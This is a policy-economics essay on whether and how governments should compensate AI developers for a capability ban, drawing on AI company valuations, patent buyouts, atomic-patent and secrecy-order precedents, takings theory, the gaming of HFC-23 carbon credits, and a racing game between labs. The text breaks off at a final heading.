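Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). In October, OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering its target (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). A statute that based compensation on OpenAI's March valuation would start from a figure about a third lower than one that used the valuation it sought in October.

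The two companies were therefore worth about $2.75 trillion together. If they lost value in the same proportions as the invented company, their market value would fall by $1.5 trillion and their unrecovered cost would be about $470 billion. The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year. Nobody knows the true proportions, but a payment based on market value could plausibly be too large for Congress to consider.

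Even the value of a single company is uncertain. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) reported on 10 November that Anthropic was aiming for at most $1.02 trillion. Eight days later, ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave a target of $1.4 trillion. The final share price of $83 was only 6% above the top of the initial range, so a change in price cannot explain most of the gap. The reports probably counted shares differently, for example by including or excluding shares that employees may acquire later. A compensation law would have to specify which shares count, because the choice could change the valuation by several hundred billion dollars.

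Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its public offering and a private sale of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That was only about 8% of its market valuation. If a ban had come the next day, the company would still have held nearly all of that money.

Spending plans are an even worse guide to loss. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and later reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. A company of that size cannot already have spent $518 billion, so most of the spending must be still to come. That future spending would become a loss only where Anthropic had signed contracts that it could neither cancel nor use for permitted work.

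The Business Times reports that chipmakers and cloud companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their own spending, much of it on data centres that AI developers would rent. If the government pays a developer for the rent still owed on an idle data centre, it should not also pay the owner for losing a tenant.

The largest figure in the debate comes from Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed wealth fund. Sanders estimated that half the stock of the large AI companies was worth $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for all of it. But the bill covers any AI-related business with annual receipts of at least $200 million, and Reason lists Nvidia, Tesla and Dell among the companies affected. OpenAI and Anthropic make up only about a fifth of the total. A capability ban would also destroy less than the companies' full value, because many of them would keep most of their business.

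Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, their price could help to estimate the loss from a ban. In the invented example, the company's market value falls by $60 million for each rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a ban. An observer who saw the value fall by that much as the chance rose from 20% to 30% could infer a total loss of $600 million. Betting markets on the bill could supply the probabilities. The method would work best after a purely political surprise, such as a close committee vote. It would mislead after an AI accident, which might make a ban more likely and also frighten away customers.

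A short interruption is easier to price than a permanent ban. According to Tom's Hardware, US export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for most of June 2026. An accountant could compare sales before, during and after such an interruption. With a permanent ban, there are no later sales to compare, and if the developer never released the model, there are no earlier sales either.

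### Profits that depend on endangering other people

All these measures except unrecovered cost include profits that the company could earn only by exposing other people to danger. There is a good argument for leaving those profits out. Suppose the forbidden models account for the full $600 million of lost value, and running them carries a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company had to pay for that risk, it would lose $400 million on the models and do better to shut them down. On this view, the ban takes nothing of value from the owners, because their gain came at other people's expense.

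The result depends on the probability. With a 0.1% chance of the same accident, the expected harm would be $100 million, and $500 million of the loss would still count. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to divide up billions of dollars, and a government that chose the number could choose one high enough to reduce its bill to zero. Developers could also point out that the law never charged them for the risk, and that carmakers and airlines keep their profits even though their products sometimes kill bystanders.

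Carmakers pay damages after many accidents, but an AI company could not pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, which weakens the comparison between them. And if the law used to let a company impose a risk, that does not give the company a right to be paid for stopping.

American courts, however, would probably not subtract expected harm from the price. They consider the danger when they decide whether the government owes anything, and then value the property at what a buyer would pay. A legislature that wanted to pay voluntarily could avoid estimating the chance of a disaster by refunding unrecovered costs and excluding expected profits from the forbidden systems. A company negotiating over its consent would still count everything it expected to earn, including earnings from dangerous systems.

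### How a patent buyout works

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a government wants to buy an invention and only the inventor knows what it is worth. In a patent buyout, the government buys a patent, usually to let everyone use the invention. The best-known case is the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography.

*Patent Buyouts* (Kremer 1998) describes how Louis Daguerre tried to sell instructions for his photographic process to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each, but nobody bought on those terms. François Arago, a politician and member of the French Academy of Sciences, then persuaded the government to buy the patent. In July 1839 it did so, in exchange for pensions of 6,000 francs a year to Daguerre and 4,000 to his partner, with half to their widows. At 5% interest, 200,000 francs would have yielded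 the same 10,000 francs a year, so the price was close to what Daguerre had asked.

France made the process free everywhere except England, where Daguerre kept his patent. Within months publishers had translated his manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and chemicals. A rival English process, whose inventor charged high fees for it, fell out of use.

Eli Whitney fared worse with the cotton gin. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, although the legislature reversed this in 1804. Kremer concludes that inventors have more reason to fear governments than governments have to fear worthless inventions. A developer that deleted its weights in return for future payments would be in a similar position to Whitney, with nothing left to withhold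 if a later Congress changed its mind.

Arago and the French government settled on a price by negotiation. Kremer, an economist, proposed an auction instead:

1. A patent owner who might want to sell asks for an auction and pays its administrative costs.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but would pay only the second-highest bid, so nobody can save money by bidding less than the patent is worth to them.
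3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's value to a private owner. Kremer suggests basing this on the third-highest bid, which one or two reckless bidders cannot distort.
4. The government multiplies the estimate by a fixed markup and offers that sum to the owner, who can refuse and keep the patent.
5. If the owner accepts, the government holds a random draw. It makes most patents free for everyone but sells a few, chosen by chance, to the highest bidder.

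The markup exists because inventions are usually worth more to the public than to their owners. Kremer cites a study of 17 innovations in which the average return was 56% for society and 25% for the inventors, and he suggests a markup of at least a factor of two.

Suppose five companies bid $120 million, $110 million, $100 million, $90 million and $60 million for a drug patent. Past auctions show that a patent is typically worth 1.1 times the third-highest bid, so the government estimates its value at $110 million. With a markup of two, the government offers the owner $220 million. If one patent in ten goes to the top bidder, there is a 90% chance that anyone may make the drug and a 10% chance that the top bidder pays the government $110 million for the patent. The average cost to the government is $220 million minus $11 million, or $209 million.

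The draw gives companies a reason to bid honestly, because any bidder might have to buy. Without it, a bid would cost nothing, and the owner could ask friendly companies to name enormous sums. Even with the draw, collusion is a serious weakness. If the owner persuaded three companies to bid $150 million each, the government's offer would rise by $110 million to $330 million. The winner would have a one-in-ten chance of paying $150 million for a patent worth $120 million, an average loss of $3 million. The owner could easily cover that with a bribe. Kremer's remedies include rewards for whistle-blowers and a power to force anyone who bids suspiciously high to buy the patent at that price.

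The markup also deals with the problem that owners know more than bidders about what their patents are worth. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between zero and $200 million, with every value equally likely, while its owner knows the exact figure. If the government offered the amount of the bid, owners would accept $100 million only for patents worth less than that, which are worth $50 million on average. Bidders who understood this would bid less, more owners of good patents would refuse, and bids would keep falling until they reached zero. With a markup of two, a bid of $100 million leads to an offer of $200 million. Every owner accepts, so the average patent sold is worth $100 million, the same as the bid.

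### Why the auction would not work for forbidden AI

The government could not hold the random draw for a model it considered too dangerous to run, because selling even one in ten forbidden models to the highest bidder would defeat the law. Without a real chance of having to buy, competitors could bid whatever they liked. They might bid high to set a generous precedent for their own models, or low to hurt a rival.

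Bidders would also know very little about what they were pricing. Kremer recommends starting with medicines because regulators have already tested them and many companies can make them. A competitor could not judge a secret model without studying its weights or training methods, and giving several companies access to them would spread the dangerous knowledge. Having only a few frontier developers also makes collusion easier.

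The purposes are also opposite, since France paid for the daguerreotype so that everyone could use it, while a capability ban is meant to stop everyone from using the banned system. This removes the case for a markup. If an invention's benefit to the public justifies paying twice its private value, the same reasoning justifies paying less than private value, perhaps nothing, for a system that endangers the public. But without a markup, bids for an asset that only its owner understands tend to collapse. A government could offer a markup anyway to learn the size of the developer's loss, but it would then pay twice that loss.

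Buying a single patent also gives the buyer control of the invention, because a patent binds everyone in the country that granted it. Buying one developer's model would leave other developers free to train similar ones, as would a closure auction. Kremer cites research in which competitors imitated 60% of a sample of patented innovations within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost. A safety law would therefore have to ban the capability for everyone, and payment could supplement the ban but not replace it.

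Kremer accepts that the auction does not suit industries with too few bidders or weak patent protection. AI has both problems. For such industries, he proposes multiplying sales after the buyout by an official estimate of the benefit from each unit sold. A forbidden model has no sales after the ban, so this formula would give zero.

Using earlier sales would avoid that result but create another problem. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, a later economics paper, models a government that bases the payment on market results such as sales, which the innovator may inflate to earn more. An AI developer that expected a payment based on last year's use could give away access to its most dangerous model in the months before a ban.

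Kremer's analysis of inventions that are worth little separately but a lot together does carry over. Suppose that a model's weights and the method for improving them are worth $10 million each on their own but $100 million as a pair. A developer could claim $90 million for the weights, since losing them reduces the pair's value by that much, and likewise $90 million for the method. The two claims add up to $180 million for assets worth $100 million. Kremer proposes buying such inventions as a package, and a compensation law should similarly value a developer's weights, methods and data together. Chips have an ordinary market, so the government could value them separately.

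### Paying for revoked atomic patents

The United States has some experience of paying for inventions that it wanted to keep out of circulation. After the Second World War, it made the production of fissionable material, the fuel for reactors and bombs, a government monopoly. In the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*, Congress barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing that material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing ones, and promised their owners "just compensation". Newman and Miller recall in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that the conflict between security and private property was most bitter over these provisions.

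The act set up a Patent Compensation Board to consider claims, and it let the government use other patents in making fissionable material without liability for infringement, as Wright (1963) explained in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*. Inventors with no patent to revoke were in a weaker position. They could apply for an "award", which the Atomic Energy Commission was free to refuse, and they first had to disclose the invention completely, according to OpenJurist's *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

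An AI law could make the same distinction. The owner of a finished model would have a right to payment, while a company with an unused idea for a stronger model could ask for a discretionary award in return for describing the idea confidentially to the regulator. This would limit what the government pays and give it information about how people might build forbidden systems. But companies could describe many speculative ideas in the hope of payment, and officials would struggle to tell which of them would have worked.

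The U.S. Code (*42 USC 2187*) requires officials setting a royalty to consider the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, and how much of the research behind it was federally funded. They may also consider what the owner spent on developing or acquiring it. Development cost would be the most workable of these factors for AI. A payment that rose with usefulness and importance would give the most to developers of the most powerful systems, which may also be the most dangerous.

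The atomic precedent is limited because the government wanted to use many of these inventions itself. In 1953, for example, it paid $300,000 to settle a claim by Enrico Fermi and other inventors of a slow-neutron process it had used to make plutonium. A royalty makes sense for an invention the government uses, but is much harder to calculate when nobody uses it. Congress has since narrowed the prohibition, and *42 USC 2181* now bars patents only on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons.

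### What inventors under secrecy orders have received

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is closer to a capability ban, because it restricts inventions whether or not the government wants them. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years. The act applies even to inventions that private inventors developed without government support, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes.

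At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Officials issued 356 new orders that year and lifted 40.

The section of the U.S. Code titled *Right to compensation* lets an inventor claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. The inventor first takes the claim to the agency that asked for the order. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

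Few secrecy orders have led to compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims filed with the Defense Department since 1945, of which nine had led to payment, ten had failed, and ten were still pending or in court. The armed services' patent board had asked for more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years, a period that included the Second World War.

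The number of claims makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Most orders cover inventions that belong to the government or its contractors, who can be paid in other ways. Only 76 of the 674 orders issued between 2020 and 2024 applied to private inventors, and many orders restrict only exports. The results of individual claims are more informative.

| Claimant | Invention | Result |
|---|---|---|
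| International Telephone and Telegraph | Radar | $1 million in 1961, plus up to $2.9 million for a 12-year licence |
| General Electric | Radar | $400,000 for past use and $875,000 for a licence, in 1977 |
| Constant | System for identifying vehicles automatically | Nothing |
| James Linick | Munitions that can correct their course | Nothing; he had claimed $2.5 million |
| Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic | Liquid spray to confuse heat-seeking missiles | $63,000 in 2015 |

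The two large companies were paid mainly because the government had used their radar inventions. Inventors who complained only about secrecy did much worse, because courts require proof of "actual damages". Maune (2012), in *Patent Secrecy Orders*, traces this rule to Constant's case, which concerned a 15-month secrecy order. Constant argued that the delay came at a critical time for the technology. The court replied that no American market for it had ever developed, and that Constant had not built or tested the system before the order ended.

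Linick could not meet this standard either. He told the court that the order made it hard to win new contracts, and the government answered that his failure to win them showed his ideas were worth little. The judge held that he had proved a bright idea but not "a valuable idea", according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. An inventor who is forbidden to show an invention to customers has little chance of proving that they would have bought it.

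The Damnjanovics, two engineers from Detroit's water department, spent five years on their claim before they sued in 2014. The Air Force then let the order lapse, saying the invention was impractical and so no threat to security. Their lawyer said the lawsuit had changed the Air Force's mind. They eventually received a settlement, but it was tiny by the radar companies' standards.

Maune argues that the government should not be able to call an invention too dangerous to publish and then deny that it has any value. This goes too far, because a dangerous invention can be unprofitable. A model that could help someone design a weapon might have few paying customers. But Maune is right that inventors often cannot produce the proof courts demand, and that the agency imposing the restriction should not also set the price. Maune proposes a board modelled on the atomic one, which would pay a reasonable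 royalty and take account of development costs even if the government never used the invention. Agencies would have two years to answer a claim before the inventor could sue.

AI developers with products on sale would have less trouble than Linick because they could show a court their revenue, but a developer with an unreleased model would have the same problem he did. A compensation law could avoid this by basing payment on audited training costs, which a company can prove without any sales, and by requiring developers to file those accounts before any ban. Maune expects the patent board to be cheap because so few inventors file claims. A board for frontier AI would also hear few claims, but a single one could cost thousands of times more than any secrecy-order settlement in the table.

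## Effects of promised payment on investment and on regulators

A promise to compensate developers would change how much they invest before any ban, and might change how readily a government imposes one. Economists first worked out both effects for land that the government might take for a road, but the reasoning applies to any investment that a new law could make worthless.

### Why full repayment causes overinvestment

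In *The Taking of Land* (1984), Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro controversially concluded that paying a landowner nothing is efficient, and paying in full is not, if the owner's investment does not affect whether the government takes the land.

An example with invented figures shows why. A firm spends $x million developing an AI model. If there is no ban, it earns $20√x million, so each extra dollar spent brings in less than the one before. There is a 50% chance of a ban, in which case the firm earns nothing.

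The example assumes that the firm must spend the money before it knows whether a ban will come, and that it cannot recover any of it. It also assumes that nothing the firm does changes the 50% chance of a ban, and that the firm cares only about its average profit. The firm's revenue is assumed to equal the product's value to society, apart from the danger that a ban would prevent. Finally, the example assumes that raising taxes to pay compensation costs society nothing beyond the money itself.

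If the government pays nothing, the firm's expected profit is ½ × 20√x − x, or 10√x − x. The firm maximizes this by spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar on average. The slope of 10√x is 5/√x, so the firm stops where 5/√x = 1, at x = 25. Society bears the same cost and gets the same revenue, so 25 is also the efficient amount. The expected net return is 10√25 − 25 = 25.

A fixed payment of F changes the firm's expected profit to 10√x + ½F − x. The firm cannot increase F by spending more, so it still invests 25.

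If the government repays lost revenue, expected profit becomes ½ × 20√x + ½ × 20√x − x, or 20√x − x. This peaks where 10/√x = 1, so the firm invests 100. If the government refunds costs instead, expected profit is ½ × 20√x + ½x − x, or 10√x − ½x. This peaks where 5/√x = ½, so the firm again invests 100. In both cases, society's expected net return is 10 × 10 − 100 = 0.

| Promise if a ban comes | Investment ($ million) | Firm's expected profit | Government's expected payment | Net return to society |
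|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Fixed sum of $40 million | 25 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Half of lost revenue | 56.25 | 56.25 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| All lost revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All costs | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the government promises to cover either all of the firm's costs or all of its lost revenue, the firm spends as if a ban were impossible. The last $75 million it spends brings in only $100 million more revenue, and only half the time. Refunding costs is cheaper for the treasury than repaying lost revenue, but it distorts investment just as much.

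The result also depends on who funds the payments. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli 2007) argues that the compensation rule does not affect investment, because owners also pay the taxes that fund compensation. In the example, a tax of half the model's potential revenue would cover the repayment of lost revenue. The firm's expected profit would fall from 20√x − x back to 10√x − x, and it would invest 25 again. This would not happen if ordinary taxpayers funded the payments to AI companies, but it could if developers paid a levy in proportion to the value at risk. They would have to pay it in advance, since a ban would hit them all at once.

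### The case for paying

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, gave the best-known practical argument for compensation. Leaving people unpaid creates what he called demoralisation costs, which include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers and the output society loses when people invest or work less because they fear similar treatment. But paying them creates settlement costs, the time and effort needed to value and settle their claims and similar ones that officials could not easily refuse.

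Michelman's rule is to compensate owners when demoralisation costs are higher than settlement costs. Suppose a ban brings a net gain of $10 billion, leaving the owners unpaid would cost $3 billion in demoralisation, and settling their claims would cost $1 billion. The government should impose the ban and pay. If settlement cost $5 billion instead, it should impose the ban without paying. If both costs were above $10 billion, it should not impose the ban.

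People go on investing even though floods and earthquakes also destroy property. Michelman supposed that deliberate losses are worse because a majority can choose its victims and impose losses repeatedly, so people put their energy into defending themselves. He offered this as the assumption that would explain existing practice, and had no evidence that it was true.

Michelman's argument applies only partly to AI. A capability ban is meant to discourage investment in dangerous systems, so discouraging some investment would be a benefit. The harm would come if investors in safe products, such as new medicines, concluded that the government might destroy the value of their investments too. Michelman thought the case for payment was stronger when a loss was clearly distinct and easy to measure, and when the benefit of the government's action was doubtful. He thought it was weaker when the losers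 had enough political influence to win concessions in other ways, as large AI companies may.

Compensation might also restrain regulators. In the worked example, a firm that has invested the efficient $25 million will earn $100 million if it is allowed to continue. A ban worth $40 million to the public would leave society $60 million worse off, but a government that pays nothing and looks only at its own budget would see a benefit and no cost. Economists call this fiscal illusion, and Blume and colleagues accepted that it might justify extra compensation.

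Repaying all lost revenue would make the government take the loss into account, but it would also lead the firm to raise its investment to $100 million. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows that a fixed payment can solve both problems. The payment, here $100 million, should equal what the firm would have earned if it had invested the efficient amount. The firm cannot raise the payment by spending more, and the government has no reason to impose a ban whose benefits are worth less than $100 million.

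The remaining argument is that a founder whose wealth is all in one company might turn down a worthwhile project because a ban could ruin them. Insurance would help, but Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private insurers cannot price the risk of legal change, so relief has to come from the government. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, also starts from the lack of such insurance but looks for a response other than compensation.

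### Legal change as an ordinary business risk

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, replied that uncertainty about the law is much like other business uncertainty. Governments do not usually compensate a company when customers lose interest in its product or a competitor invents a better one. Kaplow also argued that markets handle the risk of legal change more efficiently than governments do.

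He later compared it to building on a flood plain. People who expect to bear the cost of floods sensibly build less there. If the government promises to cover half of any damage, they build too much, and they may buy private insurance for the other half and build still more. A private insurer can charge a higher premium for a bigger building, but a government that pays after the flood charges nothing in advance. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1989) used a formal model to show that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance itself encourages risk-taking.

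Large companies often need no insurance against a ban, because their shareholders can spread their investments across many companies. This protects a pension fund with a small stake in Anthropic better than it protects employees whose savings are in their employer's shares, although employees can sell some once the shares trade publicly. Spreading investments also protects people less than usual against an AI ban, because a ban could hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders at the same time.

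Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, says that refusing to compensate the makers of banned products may not discourage dangerous products enough. If a product was always harmful but the government has only just found out, its maker keeps the profits from the years before the ban. To give the maker the right incentive from the start, the government would also have to charge it for the earlier harm. This does not apply if the product became harmful only because circumstances changed. For example, an AI model might be safe when released but become dangerous years later, when cheap laboratory equipment lets more people act on its advice.

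Kaplow also doubts that governments always regulate too much when they don't have to pay compensation. A government does not usually collect the benefits of its rules, so it might regulate too little if it had to pay for every loss. Companies facing large losses also tend to lobby harder than members of the public who would each gain a little. However, he cites a 1979 study as some evidence that having to pay restrains governments. It found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements.

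Too little regulation of AI seems more dangerous than too much. The benefit of a ban, an averted disaster, is spread across the whole public, while the cost falls on a few very rich companies. A duty to compensate those companies could make officials even more hesitant to impose a ban, especially if the money came from their own budget, as it did with American pesticide bans.

Kaplow's case against payment is strongest when the government bans only harmful products. If it sometimes bans harmless ones, fear of such bans discourages investment that society would want. In 2003 Kaplow complained that readers had often ignored the qualifications in his earlier work, but he admitted that some of his statements had shown "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

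### Paying only when a ban was unjustified

Miceli and Segerson propose a threshold rule that would make payment depend on whether the ban was justified. A court would compare the public benefit of the ban with what the firm would have earned after investing the efficient amount. The government would owe full compensation if the benefit was smaller than those earnings, and nothing otherwise.

In the worked example, the threshold is $100 million, so the government would have to repay all lost revenue after a ban worth $40 million to the public but would owe nothing after one worth $150 million. A government that wanted to save money would therefore impose only justified bans. The firm would expect no payment for those and would invest $25 million. If everyone behaved as the model predicts, the government would never pay anything, so it would not need to raise taxes.

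The rule fits American law fairly well. Courts have often refused payment when the government stopped something harmful, such as brewing in Kansas, and the Supreme Court has required payment when a regulation "goes too far". Miceli and Segerson treat these two standards as descriptions of the same test.

Kaplow's objection to rules of this kind is that if somebody can tell a ban is unjustified, it would be better to use that knowledge to stop the ban than to let it go ahead and pay compensation. He concedes that the prospect of paying might lead the government to choose better in the first place.

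A bigger problem for AI is that a court could not measure the benefit of preventing a disaster. When no disaster occurs, the developer can say the danger was imaginary.

Occasional mistakes by courts would not ruin the rule, however. Suppose courts wrongly ordered full payment after one justified ban in five. The firm's expected profit would be 10√x + ½ × ⅕ × 20√x − x, or 12√x − x, and it would invest $36 million. Society's net return would be 10 × 6 − 36, or $24 million, slightly below the best possible $25 million. If judges could do no better than guess, the firm would invest $56.25 million, the same amount as when the government promises to repay half of lost revenue.

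### Growing too valuable to stop

The simple model assumes a firm cannot change the chance of a ban. A frontier developer probably can, because a government may hesitate to close a company that supplies hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Blume and colleagues found that when owners can affect the decision, neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient.

Suppose that the firm's technology has a 50% chance of proving dangerous. If it does, a ban would be worth $320 million to the public, and the government would impose one only if the firm would lose less revenue than that. A firm that had invested $25 million would lose $100 million in revenue, so the government would ban a dangerous model. A firm that had invested $256 million would lose $320 million, so the government would not ban it.

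Without compensation, the larger investment is more profitable for the firm. It earns $320 million − $256 million = $64 million, compared with an expected $25 million from the smaller one. But society gets only $64 million from the larger investment, compared with an expected $185 million from the smaller one (half of the $100 million revenue plus half of the $320 million benefit, minus the $25 million cost).

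In this example, a fixed payment of $100 million would remove the firm's incentive to grow. If it stayed small, it would expect $50 million from sales and $50 million from compensation, minus its $25 million cost, for a profit of $75 million, compared with $64 million if it grew. The threshold rule is less helpful, because it cannot stop a government from deciding that a company has become too valuable to close.

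A developer might also rush to release a model before a ban. Suppose releasing the model's weights now would earn $60 million, while waiting a year to test them would earn $100 million, with a 50% chance that a ban comes first and leaves the developer with nothing. Waiting is worth $50 million on average, so the developer releases the weights now, and nobody can recall them. A payment of more than $20 million if a ban came would make waiting the better choice. Landowners seem to behave this way. Miceli and Segerson cite a 2003 study that found American forest owners were more likely to cut their timber early if it was near colonies of the protected red-cockaded woodpecker.

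Refusing to pay works only if companies believe the government will keep refusing. Governments sometimes pay anyway, as Alberta did with coal companies to which it probably owed nothing. In the worked example, a developer that thought there was a 50% chance that Congress would later repay its lost revenue would invest $56.25 million, even though the law promised nothing. A large developer with many employees and investors has more reason to expect repayment than a startup does.

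### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Evidence from the chemical industry shows how companies can behave when payment rises with their output. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell the credits to rich countries. Each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

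Credits for destroying the waste made it more valuable than the product. At €10 a credit, destroying the waste from making one kilogram of HCFC-22 could earn about €3.51 and cost about €0.09. The HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60.

The scheme's designers foresaw the problem and excluded new factories. They also limited each factory's credits according to its past production and its past ratio of waste to HCFC-22, up to a maximum of 3%. But Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the designers announced the programme in 2003 and counted production through 2004, which gave managers time to raise their limits.

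Among participating factories with several years of data, production grew by about 50% between 2002 and 2004, while analysts had predicted 33% growth for the industry. The 19 factories in the scheme had an average waste rate of 2.99%, almost exactly the maximum, while an American factory had achieved 1.3%. These figures are suspicious but not conclusive, because demand for refrigerants was also growing and the factories may have been less efficient.

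*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) has better evidence because it compares the same factories at different times. They produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Some sharply cut or stopped HCFC-22 production once they had reached their limit for credits.

Russian factories took part in a separate scheme called Joint Implementation. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines how the chance to earn more credits affected their production of HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. Three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised waste production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities*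 (2015) reports that output of the main product did not rise to match at at least two of the factories. Growing demand is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the timing suggests that the safeguards had been working.

Munnings and colleagues judged the United Nations scheme as a whole more favourably. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico that accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 covered by the scheme, and compared the credits with three estimates of what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. Some credits rewarded no real reduction, but because of the fixed limits, factories also destroyed a lot of gas without earning credits for it, and the two amounts were nearly equal. That result depends on how fast production would have grown without the scheme. The underlying forecasts of HFC-23 emissions from developing countries between 2002 and 2013 ranged from 84,000 to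 145,000 tonnes. Even if the totals balanced, factories still had a reason to make extra waste.

Chemical companies could collect credits year after year, whereas compensation for a ban would be a single payment that might never come, so AI developers would probably respond less strongly to it. But a law that paid for each forbidden model a company deleted, or for each dollar it had spent, would also reward companies for having more to give up.

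### Cut-off dates, fixed sums and safety conditions

A cut-off date is the simplest remedy. If a firm has spent $25 million by that date and the government promises to refund only that amount, further spending cannot increase the refund. The refund could also shrink as chips and other equipment age.

The cutoff date for investments that count toward compensation should be earlier than its announcement. Otherwise companies could rush to spend money while it still counted, much as the chemical factories had time to raise their limits in 2004. Germany's Constitutional Court used past dates to decide which of the nuclear companies' investments counted. For an AI law, the date could be the day a legislator introduced the bill. This would not completely remove the incentive to rush, because companies might expect a later bill to have a later date.

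Fixed sums avoid the need to trace each dollar, but someone has to choose the amount. If every AI company could claim the same sum, people would set up companies just to collect it. The government could instead set a separate amount for each existing developer, based on its audited accounts from a past date. Some companies would receive more than they lost and others less, but none could increase its payment by spending more.

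*The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the environmental group NRDC, proposed another way to limit payments. Factories would receive the agreed extra cost of destroying the gas plus a reasonable return, instead of the market value of the credits. An AI law could similarly cover the cost of closing a project safely, such as securing or deleting the weights, without refunding the project itself. Developers would then have little reason to start a forbidden project in the hope of payment.

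Payment could also depend on how a firm had behaved. In the worked example, the government could repay lost revenue only to a firm that had invested no more than $25 million. The firm would expect a profit of $75 million if it stayed within that limit and less than $25 million if it went over. Kaplow warns that judging whether an investment was efficient would be very difficult. It would be easier to check whether a developer had reported dangerous test results promptly, protected its weights from theft and kept to a published limit on computation.

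Safety conditions alone would not prevent overinvestment. In the worked example, a developer that met every condition and expected a full refund would still invest $100 million, so the law would also need a cut-off date or a fixed sum. A careful company that entered the industry after the cut-off would get nothing, but it would know that before spending any money.

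## Whether payment would make AI labs cooperate

Some AI labs might willingly stop building more capable models if they were sure their competitors would stop too. In an example with invented figures, two labs each choose between racing to build such models and stopping and selling the ones they already have. The table gives each lab's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| | Lab B races | Lab B stops |
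|---|---|---|
| **Lab A races** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets 60, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A stops** | A gets 5, B gets 60 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both stop than if both race, because each saves the cost of its next model. But Lab A earns $25 billion more by racing, whatever Lab B does. It gets $60 billion instead of $35 billion if Lab B stops, and $30 billion instead of $5 billion if Lab B races. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets $30 billion.

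A government that relied on the labs to stop racing voluntarily would therefore have to pay each one at least $25 billion. If it banned both labs from racing and enforced the ban, it would not have to pay them, because each lab's profit would rise from $30 billion to $35 billion.

Cheaper offers would fail. If the government promised $25 billion only to a lab that stopped while its competitor raced, a lab would no longer need to fear stopping alone, but it would still be tempted by the $60 billion it could gain from racing alone. If the government paid only when both labs stopped, a lab would keep racing if it doubted that its competitor would stop.

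Paying a lab to stop requires inspectors to check that it has stopped, which is much of the work of enforcing a ban. Payment could still help if the inspectors sometimes missed violations. Suppose a lab makes a profit of $35 billion if it obeys a ban and $60 billion if it cheats undetected, but loses all its profit if caught. A lab that cares only about profit will then obey only if its chance of getting caught is at least 42%. If the government also paid each lab $40 billion, which the lab would lose if caught cheating, a 25% chance would be enough.

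An additional fine of $40 billion would have the same effect at no public cost, provided the lab could pay it. Compensation makes more sense for labs that the government cannot fine, such as foreign ones.

### When one lab is ahead

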